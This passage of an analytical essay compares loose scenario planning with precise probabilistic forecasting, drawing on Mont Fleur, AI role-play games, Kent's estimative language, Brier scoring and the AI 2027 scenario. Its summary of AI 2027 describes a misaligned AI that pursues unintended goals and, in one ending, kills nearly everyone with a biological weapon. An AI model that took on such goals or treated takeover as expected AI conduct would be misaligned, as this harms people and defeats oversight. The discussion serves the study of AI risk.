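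South Africa's other scenario projects offer a better, though rough, comparison. In 1986 the mining company Anglo American began to publicise a choice between a "High Road" and a "Low Road", which it presented to between 25,000 and 30,000 people. A few years later two financial companies, Nedcor and Old Mutual, sponsored a study that Galer considers more rigorous than the High Road or Mont Fleur. Its team presented it to 45,000 people, yet Galer's impression is that fewer planners know of it. Rigour evidently didn't make the study memorable, but looseness alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the High Road included a figure for growth, approaching ten per cent a year, and still became famous. Short names and a clear choice may have mattered more than the absence of numbers.

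### Letting players fill the gaps

Role-play lets participants change the story, whereas readers of the printed Mont Fleur report could only argue about how much compromise was too much. When one player proposes a compromise and another rejects it, both have to deal with the result in the next round. The designer can leave the course of events open because the players will decide it.

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin 2024, first published in 2019) makes the case for using loose scenarios as a basis for discussion. It compares ways of exploring the future of AI, from novels to data trends, by what they offer and what they require. Novelists can imagine freely but are drawn to extremes, and film-makers tend to give AI a body. Surveys of experts show what they believe but not why. Measurements of past progress are hard to dispute but hard to extrapolate. In most of these methods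 the audience only listens. Participants in workshops and role-plays can change the story, but these formats take time and skilled facilitators, and gaps in the group's knowledge can derail the conversation.

Avin found few role-plays about AI and thought the field was neglecting them. He did not recommend them as forecasts. *Exploring artificial intelligence futures*, the original version, states in its abstract that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but that several can help people create "common languages" for discussing which futures they want.

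Avin's survey led directly to a game called Intelligence Rising, which he developed with Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox. Its players form teams that represent governments and AI companies. The work is divided roughly as follows:

- **The designers fix** the teams, the starting situation and a tree of technologies, which sets out the advances that players need before they can reach others.
- **The players supply** the strategy. They choose what to research and what policies to adopt, and they negotiate, make promises and sometimes break them.
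- **The facilitator decides** what happens when a player tries something that the rules don't cover. Dice settle some of the uncertain outcomes.

In such a game, nobody has to define "governments struggle to keep up" in advance. A player running a government may spend a turn on a new law, then find that a company has built something the law doesn't mention. Another may discover that the companies' systems are better than the state's. The two readings of "keep up" become two different problems, and the players can discuss which is worse.

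*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports on more than thirty events of 3 to 70 participants each, and calls role-play promising both for training and for exploring possible futures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games. It describes races between developers that destabilise the game world, fragile international agreements, and the importance of cybersecurity.

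These patterns are useful as questions to take into a policy meeting, but they are poor evidence about how governments and companies would behave. The people who report them also designed or ran the game. If the technology tree rewards whoever develops a technology first, players will race, and a different tree might make them more patient. Players' expectations also affect the outcome, since someone who arrives believing an AI race is inevitable will probably help start one.

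An outsider has fewer ways to contribute to a finished predictive model. Someone who doubts the earlier estimate of AI's share of research can dispute only the equation's inputs, coefficients or choice of variables. The defence official's worry about state-owned systems doesn't affect the result until a modeller turns it into one of these. The model's advantage is that anyone can see how far a lower coefficient reduces the answer, and everyone who runs it with the same inputs gets the same result. By contrast, when a facilitator rules that a treaty collapses, the players may never learn what assumption lay behind the ruling, and another facilitator might have ruled differently.

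Loose scenarios let people with different concerns help to write the story, including people who could not supply a number. The case for looseness is limited to this, because modellers can also involve outsiders while still choosing the variables, and a detailed story can also start an argument, as AI 2027 did.

### What an open discussion can hide

A loose scenario still has authors, who decide what readers will discuss. Galer quotes Patrick Bond, who complained in 1993 that the "carefully handpicked participants" in South Africa's scenario exercises cared more about reaching a deal than about good analysis. The economic historian Sampie Terreblanche saw much of the scenario work as an effort by large companies to protect their position under democracy, partly by stressing the danger of spending too much on the poor. *The future of white South Africa*, a 2014 review in Africa Is Country,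 extends the complaint to the whole method, arguing that the planner's ideology determines what information goes in and therefore which scenarios come out.

Galer replies to Bond that a scenario process can help opponents to talk even if the analysis is poor. This fairly answers the charge of bad analysis, but not the charge of bias, because a common language can favour one side. The Mont Fleur questions allowed for a government that spends too much, but the set has no story in which high spending succeeds, or in which a cautious government stays within its budget and leaves most people poor. Readers could also tell from the names what they were meant to think of the stories before reading them. In a satire from December 1992, held by South African History Online, an invented television panellist calls the country's scenario sets "pure medieval morality play", with hell on one side and heaven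 on the other. This bias could arise without anyone at Mont Fleur acting in bad faith, because a group that removes stories for being implausible will tend to keep the ones its own members find reasonable. Kahane regrets that the team did not include the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in the country's politics, whose members might have found different stories plausible.

People who agree on a loose text may be agreeing only on its words. Kahane writes that the Mont Fleur participants agreed that socialism could not work. According to the 1992 report, they agreed to something weaker. They accepted a market-oriented economy for the next decade, which the more radical members saw as a way of keeping the socialist project alive. Both sides could honestly support the Flamingos, but they had not settled their dispute. Putting it off may have been wise in 1992, when a political settlement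 was more urgent. The ministry's guests may have no such reason to wait. They might all sign a statement that governments should "keep up" and then discover at the first budget meeting that one wanted inspectors and another wanted computers. A facilitator could easily catch this by asking each person, before they leave, to write down what the group has agreed to do.

Abdallah and Langley (2014), in *The Double Edge of Ambiguity in Strategic Planning*, followed one such text, a cultural organisation's strategic plan, from its writing into its use. At first the ambiguity helped, much as Eisenberg would have expected, because people with different aims found support in the plan for their own projects and took them up with enthusiasm. But as they all pursued their own readings, the projects came into conflict and the organisation risked taking on too much. One case can't show how often this happens,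 but it suggests that a plan needs to become more precise when people start to spend money on it, even if looseness helped them accept it.

In other cases nobody acts. In *Confronting Strategic Inertia in a Top Management Team* (2002), Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright describe a failure of their own. They ran a scenario exercise for a company's senior managers, and the stories brought out threats to which the managers saw no good response. The managers did not use the scenarios to change direction. Hodgkinson and Wright explain this with a psychological theory of decisions under stress. People who see serious risks in every option, and little hope of finding a better one, tend to put off the decision, pass it to somebody else, or talk themselves into the course they already prefer. The case should worry defenders of strategic conversation, because the managers did talk, and the discussion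 seems to have made the decision harder to face.

Richard Whittington, a scholar of strategy, replied in 2006 that the failure might have had more to do with how the facilitators ran the exercise, but Hodgkinson and Wright rejected this interpretation. Defenders can also point to the Scottish workshop. Its participants also imagined a collective failure, but according to Burt and colleagues they responded without denial or blame and looked for an arrangement that would suit everyone. Perhaps it helped that no single organisation was responsible for the missing trees. Neither case had a comparison group, so both are compatible with the view that scenarios work when someone runs them well. That view is hard to refute if "well" is defined by whether the scenarios worked. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* identifies a related problem in the literature as a whole, which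 has many success stories but few rigorous evaluations.

Participants may also leave motivated but without the power to act. Cairns and Wright warn that powerful people can support a local plan in public and work against it in private, and they want scenario groups to consider in advance who might block them. They cite a review of 23 participatory scenario projects from 2003 to 2014, which found evidence of effects lasting more than a year in only two. The other 21 may have had effects that nobody recorded. Cairns and Wright argue that researchers would have to return to a broad sample of projects a decade or more after they ended to find out.

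## The case for stating forecasts precisely

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates advised the American government to treat an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the office's leaders, what odds the office had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

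In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) used the episode to argue that analysts should make their odds clear. Forecasters have since built a broader case on the same complaint, roughly that people learn nothing from a claim that cannot turn out wrong. That is too strong, since the South Africans at Mont Fleur learned a good deal about each other from stories that nobody could have scored for accuracy. But they could not learn from those stories how accurate their own expectations were, which is what forecasters care about.

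### Poets and mathematicians

Kent's remedy was a short list of phrases with fixed meanings. He first tried eleven phrases, but decided that intelligence was rarely good enough to support such fine distinctions, and that words could not convey them anyway. He ended up with five:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
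| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

As this report uses the terms, the phrases became imprecise rather than vague, although the list has small gaps (no phrase covers a 15 per cent chance).

Kent also allowed statements without odds. When analysts had to report on an important matter and could say only that it was neither certain nor impossible, he wanted them to call it "possible", with no modifier. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because it implied odds without stating them. He also warned that readers who see too many bare "possibles" will stop paying attention to them. Kent's position is closer to Shell's than it first appears, because he accepted that nobody can state odds for some futures. But he wanted analysts to admit this openly, and only rarely.

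Kent called the colleagues who resisted him "poets" and those on his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose it. Kent conceded this point: "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." The CIA's later introduction to Kent's essay records that his efforts to quantify "did not prevail".

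The poets were right that readers interpret estimates differently, but this is also a reason to give them a number. Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, printed after Kent's essay, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement on other expressions. The best-known example of such a misunderstanding is from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff about a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the Chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent but wrote that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

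Good Judgment, a company that trains forecasters, uses the phrase "a fair chance" as an exercise. Participants in one workshop put it anywhere from 15 to 75 per cent, with a median of 60. The exercise shows how easily professionals can take opposite advice from the same sentence, although a single workshop isn't a careful survey. Nobody knows whether Kennedy would have cancelled the landing if he had read "30 per cent" instead.

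### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. For one event with a yes-or-no outcome, it is

(forecast − outcome)²

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50 per cent will always score 0.25. Here is what the different readings of "a fair chance" would score:

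| Reading | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 30% (what the Chiefs meant) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The phrase "a fair chance" can't be scored, because the formula needs a number. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* suggests inferring a probability from the wording and scoring that instead. This would let researchers assess the many published forecasts that come without numbers, but the score for "a fair chance" would depend heavily on who inferred the probability.

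Squaring the error has a useful effect. Suppose the ministry's adviser believes that an event has probability p, but reports q. On his own view, he should expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the second term on the right, and the first is smallest when q = p, so he does best by reporting what he believes. If he thinks the chance is 20 per cent and says 60 to sound bold, he adds (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16 to his expected score.

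The event also needs a clear test. If two judges disagree about what counts as "much", one may decide that the event happened and score a 20 per cent forecast at 0.64, while the other decides that it didn't and scores the same forecast at 0.04. Even when judges agree on the outcome, forecasters need scores on many questions to tell skill from luck, because a person who gave 20 per cent to something that then happened may have judged badly or just been unlucky.

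Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied political forecasts since the 1980s, thinks that pundits benefit from staying out of such tests. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says they have learned to seem to make risky predictions without doing so. They describe a vivid future, very good or very bad, and leave out the conditions, the date and the likelihood. Tetlock calls their qualifiers "vague verbiage", but admits that using them is rational in a world full of surprises, because a pundit who made clear predictions would often lose face. His description also fits some scenarios well. Scenario writers mislead no one if they say plainly that the story is not a prediction, but those who leave that out and then claim credit when part of the story comes true are doing what Tetlock complains of.

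### What rounding costs

Critics of numerical forecasts could still argue that an analyst who writes "70 per cent" may know nothing that "likely" would have left out, and may just be overconfident. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team co-led by Tetlock that took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

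The volunteers had given their forecasts as percentages. Friedman and colleagues sorted these into a few broad categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal categories, for instance, everything from 67 to 100 per cent became 83.3. They chose categories to match the ways American intelligence analysts write. Phrases such as "we judge" say only that something is more likely than not, which makes two categories. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence make three, and official lists of probability words have seven. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average:

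| Forecasters | Two categories | Three | Seven of equal width | Seven official ones (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in groups | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

The figures for superforecasters look absurdly large because their errors were so small. Someone who says 98 per cent and is right scores 0.0004. Rounded to 75 per cent, the same forecast scores 0.0625, which is still good but more than 150 times as large. The median loss for superforecasters when their forecasts were rounded to two categories, 142 per cent, is probably a fairer guide.

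These results are strong evidence against writing "we judge" without saying how likely the event is. They are much weaker evidence against a list like Kent's, because the seven official categories reduce most forecasters' accuracy by less than one per cent. But that calculation assumes that readers know exactly what range each word covers. Kennedy didn't, so the real loss is probably larger. "Plausible" is worse than any of the official terms, because nobody has given it a range.

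Even for the best forecasters, extra precision eventually stops being useful. Friedman and colleagues estimated how many categories each person's probability scale could be divided into before finer divisions made no detectable difference to accuracy. For the average superforecaster, it was about eleven. A superforecaster's 20 per cent therefore usually means something different from 30, but perhaps not from 22. Forecasters outside the top group were somewhat overconfident at the extremes. Rounding any of their forecasts that were below 15 or above 85 per cent slightly improved the median score but made the average worse.

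Kent's division between poets and mathematicians mattered less than he thought. Practice, an hour's training in probability and working in a team predicted who gained from precision, while education, skill with numbers and style of thinking did not. The project had assigned people to the training and the teams at random. An official who dislikes numbers therefore can't assume that his own numerical forecasts would be worthless.

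One weakness of the design is that every volunteer answered in percentages, so nobody knows how the same people would have done with words. People who must produce a number may think harder about the question. Friedman and colleagues reply that an analyst has to place a judgement somewhere on the scale before picking a word for it. This is true of an analyst who follows an official list of words, but less obviously true of the board that approved "serious possibility".

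The findings weaken one of the objections that Shackle and Keynes raised. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) observe in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* that many people doubt a unique event can have a probability, while others answer that every event is unique in some way and that its uniqueness depends on what one compares it with. The tournament showed that the probabilities people gave for elections and nuclear tests carried information, which arbitrary numbers would not have done, though it did not settle what such a probability is.

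### Narrow answers and true ones

Scenario writers can be vague about ranges as well as probabilities. A forecaster who wants to be right can give a very wide range, such as saying that AI will do between 1 and 99 per cent of AI research. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied how people weigh accuracy against informativeness when they judge such estimates. In three studies, participants ranked estimates by preference. One item, which Yaniv and Foster (1997) describe, asked for the number of countries in the United Nations, then 159. Given the answers "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", 90 per cent of participants preferred the first, even though only the second was correct.

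Yaniv and Foster found that an additive model fitted the rankings, with one penalty for error and another for width. For a rough idea of how this works, measure the error as the distance from the middle of the range to the truth, divided by the width, and take the natural logarithm of the width as the second penalty:

- For "140 to 150", the error is 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4 and the width adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3, for a total of 3.7.
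- For "50 to 300", the error is 16 ÷ 250 ≈ 0.06 and the width adds ln 250 ≈ 5.5, for a total of about 5.6.

The narrow answer has the lower total even though it misses the true value. Dividing by the width also reflects a point in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) that people judge an error by how precise an answer the speaker chose to give.

This supports the forecasters in one way, because a scenario that would fit almost any future is useless to the people who asked for it. But it should also worry them, because if readers prefer a narrow answer that is wrong, they will push experts to be more exact than their knowledge allows. The ministry's budget office might well have preferred "60 per cent" to "between 40 and 80" for this reason. A blog post written with the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern uses the same trade-off to explain why people give ranges that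 are too narrow. They may be trying to say something useful, and be less sure of it than the range suggests. A scoring rule gives the adviser a reason to resist the pressure only if somebody scores the forecasts.

### Vague terms between people who want the same thing

Tetlock's pundits gain from vagueness because they want something different from their audience. It is harder to explain why people who share a goal are constantly vague with each other. The economist Barton Lipman has worked on this puzzle since 1999, and he writes in the abstract of *Why is Language Vague?* (2025) that he doesn't know the answer.

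In Lipman's model, a speaker observes something and sends one of a limited number of messages to a listener, who then acts. Both receive the same payoff. In his example, the speaker describes a visitor to a colleague who has to meet the visitor at the airport. The colleague can see who is taller than whom but can't measure anyone, and may approach only one person. Suppose that two strangers are waiting beside the visitor, and the speaker can say only "short" or "tall". The pair do best if the speaker says "tall" whenever the visitor is above the median height and "short" otherwise, and the colleague approaches the tallest of the three on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short". If heights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the colleague finds the visitor 58 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for a blind guess.

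Now let the speaker use "tall" more as people really do, with no fixed boundary. In this invented variation, a visitor of height h gets the word "tall" with probability h, and "short" otherwise. The visitor is the tallest of the three with probability h², because both strangers must be shorter, and the shortest with probability (1 − h)². Averaged over all heights, the colleague succeeds with probability

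∫₀¹ h·h² dh + ∫₀¹ (1 − h)(1 − h)² dh = ¼ + ¼ = ½

The pair does eight percentage points worse with the blurred boundary. Lipman proves more generally that a vague term can never do better than the best precise one, though it may do as well in special cases. Using a word without a fixed boundary amounts to picking a boundary at random each time one speaks. The word then does as well as those boundaries do on average, which can't be better than the best of them.

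A scenario can be precise without being detailed. Lipman counts a word as precise if it picks out a well-defined set, however large. "Above six feet" is therefore precise, though less informative than "six foot two". In the airport example, the best possible use of "tall" covers half of everyone alive. The theorem is an argument against terms with borderline cases, such as "powerful AI", and does not weaken the case for general scenarios.

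Lipman concludes that the model must be missing something, not that people should stop using vague words. For example, remembering exact boundaries may be harder than using a vague term, though he knows of no model that shows this. In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) argue that vague words can be strictly more informative than precise ones. Someone who saw the visitor only from a distance can honestly say "tall" without knowing enough to say "above six feet". Lipman answers that the speaker could do at least as well by stating a probability for each height, if that were as easy. This is close to the forecasters' advice to use a number instead of a vague word. But Lipman agrees that real people often have no such probabilities, only "a vague view of the world", and no theory yet describes what they know.

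He also suggests that contracts often require "appropriate care" because the parties expect situations they can't yet imagine and don't want to be bound by exact terms when those arise. Shell's planners gave much the same reason for distrusting a complete list of outcomes. A ministry that wrote a threshold of 50 per cent into its plans might likewise find in 2032 that counting the hours people would have needed no longer measured anything important. This seems the best defence of vagueness among people with a common purpose, though it is stronger for commitments to act than for forecasts.

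The theorem also stops applying when interests conflict. Suppose the ministry's adviser wants a bigger budget for his unit. If the minister acts on whatever probability he gives her, he may tell her 60 per cent when he believes 20. She knows this, so she ignores him and doesn't learn what he knows. Lipman cites work by De Jaegher, and by Blume and Board, in which noise in a message can help people with conflicting interests communicate. A listener who isn't sure what a message means reacts to it less strongly, so the speaker gains less by exaggerating and may stay closer to the truth. The trade unionist and the AI executive at the ministry's workshop are in a similar position, so Lipman's result doesn't answer Eisenberg's case for strategic ambiguity. It applies better to the ministry's own staff, who have to plan together afterwards.

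### Putting probabilities on scenarios

Some of the first corporate scenarios had probabilities. General Electric's planners assigned intuitive probabilities to their four scenarios of American consumer markets, published in 1971, while Wack's team at Shell refused to assign any. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) recounts this history and gives the arguments on each side. Millett worked at Battelle, an American research institute whose software applied cross-impact analysis to as many as 24 factors, compared with two in the usual scenario grid, and ranked the resulting combinations of outcomes by how often they came up.

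Millett reports the familiar objections that numbers draw attention away from unlikely but important futures, suggest more accuracy than anyone has, and tend to be extrapolated from past trends. He adds that teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are, so asking for numbers damages the unity that the exercise was meant to build.

He doubts that executives consider every scenario fairly when the probabilities are left out. In his experience, they favour the ones they find "most interesting", which tend to suit the company's culture and hopes. Assigning probabilities forces them to consider likely scenarios that they dislike. It also makes people explain their judgements, so that others can criticise them, and people can revise the probabilities when news arrives. Finally, it separates what is likely from what is desirable, a distinction that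 the names of the Mont Fleur scenarios somewhat blurred.

A team's disagreement over numbers can be an argument for or against using probabilities. The ministry should want to know about the disagreement before it spends any money, but perhaps not on the first morning of a workshop. Millett would use probabilities if there is enough time and money, the team is comfortable with them, and the organisation trusts numbers more than purely qualitative reasoning.

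These are sensible conditions for getting managers to listen, but they have little to do with whether anyone knows enough to give a probability. A company full of engineers might accept numbers that have no basis. Millett draws on more than 100 projects, mostly using the method that his employer and later his own firm offered to clients, but he doesn't report how accurate the probabilities turned out to be. His case for making judgements explicit is persuasive without that evidence, but a claim that the probabilities were accurate would need it.

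### Ten weeks and ten years

Forecasters' track record comes mostly from short-term questions. In Friedman and colleagues' data, volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The researchers found that precision helped over the longer periods in their data as well as the shorter ones, and that easy last-minute forecasts did not explain the result. But the tournament could use only questions that would resolve while it was running, and the researchers say their data can't describe forecasts several years ahead. The result may therefore not extend to the ministry's horizon of 2035.

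A forecaster with a ten-week question soon learns the outcome and can adjust, while one with a ten-year question may retire before the outcome is known. Ten-year questions also have fewer past cases for comparison and leave more time for events that nobody has listed. It is quite possible that superforecasters who can use eleven categories at ten weeks can use only two or three at ten years, or that their numbers do no better than a constant guess. Short-range success doesn't rule this out, though the lack of long-range scores doesn't show that long-range forecasts are worthless.

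The tournament's questions also covered a limited range of subjects, because each had to be worded precisely enough for a judge to decide the answer. "Will governments struggle to keep up?" could not have appeared. A question about whether a parliament will pass a certain law by a certain date could replace it, but people could forecast that well without learning much about what worried the ministry. Tetlock has taken this problem seriously, and later worked with J. Peter Scoblic on ways to connect long-range scenarios to short-range questions.

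Part of the forecasters' case holds however far ahead a forecast looks, because it concerns what readers understand and doesn't depend on scoring the forecast for accuracy. "Serious possibility" would have meant 20 per cent to one board member and 80 per cent to another whether the attack was due in 1951 or 1971. If the adviser has a rough probability in mind for the early 2030s, the minister will understand him better if he says "about 20 per cent, and I could easily be wrong" than if he says "plausible", though she has no evidence yet that his 20 per cent is more accurate than somebody else's 40.

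## The case for writing one detailed story

The minister can learn from an estimate such as "about 20 per cent" how likely a future is, but not what her ministry would be doing in it. Somebody has to write the story to work that out, and some scenario writers think it should be as detailed as possible, with months, numbers and named places. These writers need not be more confident than Shell's planners were, since an author can describe every month of the next five years and still think the whole story very unlikely because of the conjunction rule.

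Herman Kahn argued in the 1960s that anyone who writes a scenario has to face details that are easy to avoid in an abstract discussion. A ministry can write "governments struggle to keep up" in a report without deciding what any government does. An official who has to write the events of March 2031 must decide who in the ministry first hears that a company has automated its laboratory, and whether that person has the power to do anything. She may find that she doesn't know who has that power, which is worth learning even if nothing like this happens.

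Kahn's argument supports detail but doesn't require a single story. A group could write four detailed stories, but detail takes so much work that most authors stop at one or two.

### From a blog post to AI 2027

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post describing what he expected to happen in AI over the next five years. In an introduction that a reader named Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo says he had meant to continue until AI surpassed people but "chickened out".

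In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as the post predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. A predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he helped write the sequel, and a list of correct predictions means little unless we know what other well-informed people expected in 2021. But he could identify the two timing errors only because Kokotajlo had given dates. If the post had said "during the 2020s", both predictions would have counted as correct.

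Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group. They found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague" and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as they could, although this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. Eli Lifland, another of the five authors, gives their reasons in an interview on the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026). He says many people had warned that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through how. A concrete account gives critics something to disagree with and helps people who agree with it decide what to work on. Readers are also more likely to finish a story than an abstract argument, and to feel that the problem is real.

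Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and started again. They drew on trends, wargames and comments from experts, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The result follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Here are some of the events:

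| Period | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain is building data centres that can train a model with a thousand times the computing power used for GPT-4. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. |
| Early 2026 | AI assistants make OpenBrain's work on algorithms 50 per cent faster. |
| Mid-2026 | China, with about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, begins to nationalise its AI research and builds a data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. |
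| Late 2026 | The stock market has risen 30 per cent in a year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. |
| February 2027 | China steals the files that make up OpenBrain's best model. |
| Rest of 2027 | AI automates coding, then AI research, and becomes much better than the best people at every intellectual task. |

By then OpenBrain has signs that its AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other OpenBrain slows down for a few months, and the committee narrowly keeps control.

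AI 2027 also defines some of its terms precisely. "50 per cent faster" means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Unlike "much" in the ministry's sentence, this figure has no borderline cases, although nobody can directly observe how long the same progress would have taken without AI.

### One story out of many

AI 2027 places China's main AI development site at the Tianwan nuclear plant, without strong evidence that China would choose it. One defense of this detail is that any real future will contain details just as specific. If someone rolls a die ten times, the chance of any given sequence is about 1 in 60 million, yet one of those sequences will come up. On this view, a detailed story is one sample from a wide distribution, so readers should ask whether something like it could happen and expect many of the particulars to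 be wrong.

Thinking in samples also corrects the mistake, which careful writers can make, of always choosing the most likely outcome. Lifland imagines a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event each month. A writer making this mistake would never include one, but over two years the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 should probably have included more strange events, though each would have given critics something to ridicule.

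AI 2027 isn't a random sample, however. On the most important points, such as the date and whether the AI is misaligned, its authors tried to write what they thought most likely. They filled in the rest with very different amounts of thought. Lifland recalls putting the chance that the AI would develop the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He thinks a misaligned AI would be less than 50 per cent likely to kill everyone. When the interviewer asked why the AI waits two years before it attacks, Lifland said the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing. Readers can't tell from the prose that the authors researched computing power at length but chose 2030 for the attack fairly casually.

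A single sample also reveals little about the range it came from. In the story, the transition from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone at everything takes a year. The estimate that it could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years, appears only in an explanatory box beside the narrative. The ministry would need very different plans for ten weeks and for five years.

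The second ending helps a little. Lifland says the team wanted to show what success might involve and worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. They also tried to write a version in which people slowed down for much longer, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. He considers this useful evidence of how hard a long pause would be. It is some evidence, but the same few people chose the assumptions, and another team might have written a realistic version.

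### Testing a policy in a story

The AI Futures Project also uses detailed stories to test policies, which it calls scenario scrutiny. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the test as trying to write a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each person, company and government is acting in its own interests. If the writer can't finish such a story without making somebody behave oddly, the policy probably has a weakness.

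The project's best example comes from its own work. It wanted to recommend that the United States and China pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The test went roughly like this:

1. **Write the agreement into the story.** Both governments sign, and each promises to stop at a certain level of ability.
2. **Ask what each side does next.** Both had been racing, so each has a reason to continue in secret and to suspect the other of doing so.
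3. **Find what the agreement needs.** Each side must be able to check that the other has stopped, which takes special technology.
4. **Look at the date.** At that point in the story, much of the technology doesn't exist.
5. **Go back and change the plan.** The writers added a crash programme to develop it, earlier in the story.

An arms control expert could have told the project at the start that a treaty needs verification. The story was more useful for the fourth step, because its dated sequence of events showed that the technology would arrive too late. A proposal like "We should pause, with proper verification" can seem complete without saying when verification would begin. The exercise also changed what the project thought governments should do now.

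That plan became part of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project describes the scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction, but considers it "plausible enough to aim for". In Börjeson and colleagues' terms, it is a normative scenario, and it shows that writers can work out a future step by step without claiming that it will happen.

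Other tests depend more on the story. Suppose a legislator wants to make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. The project tests this policy in late 2027 of its earlier scenario, when OpenBrain has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may be misaligned, and DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of the AI if it goes ahead and loses the race if it stops, so the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects its choice. The project concludes that liability misses what is important, but admits that someone mainly worried about criminals using AI could write a different story in which liability works well. The test therefore shows that the policy fails in one future, and people still have to argue about how likely that future is.

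The test is easier to pass than it looks, because the same person writes the policy and everyone's reaction to it. The project accepts that a good story isn't sufficient, and compares it to the blueprint that a builder must submit with a bid. It also runs role-plays in which other people speak for the governments and companies and can refuse to cooperate, which is a better check on wishful thinking than relying on the author to be honest.

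A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often don't follow their country's interests, so a plan that assumes they will is unrealistic. The project replied that the assumption is a sanity check. A plan may rely on a president behaving irrationally, as long as its author says so and gives reasons to expect it.

The AI Futures Project lists other drawbacks. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and its readers may argue over trivial details. Its writer may feel more certain after writing it, while still confused about the parts she skipped. The largest danger is probably that people will plan only for the future they have read about. Rolls-Royce avoided this by testing each proposal against three scenarios, though they were much less detailed. The project would like to write many detailed scenarios, but AI 2027 took more than a year.

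### The model behind the story

AI 2027 came with research supplements, including a model of when AI would surpass the best programmers. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of that model. The model relied partly on "time horizons", the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. These horizons had been doubling every several months. One version of the model assumed that each doubling would be faster than the last, and titotal argued that this assumption had little evidence behind it and largely determined the result.

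Some invented figures show why it matters so much whether each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months and every later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, n doublings take 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so even an infinite number would take only 50 months.

| Each doubling takes | 10 doublings (tasks about 1,000 times longer) | 20 doublings (about a million times longer) |
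|---|---|---|
| The same time as the last | 50 months | 100 months |
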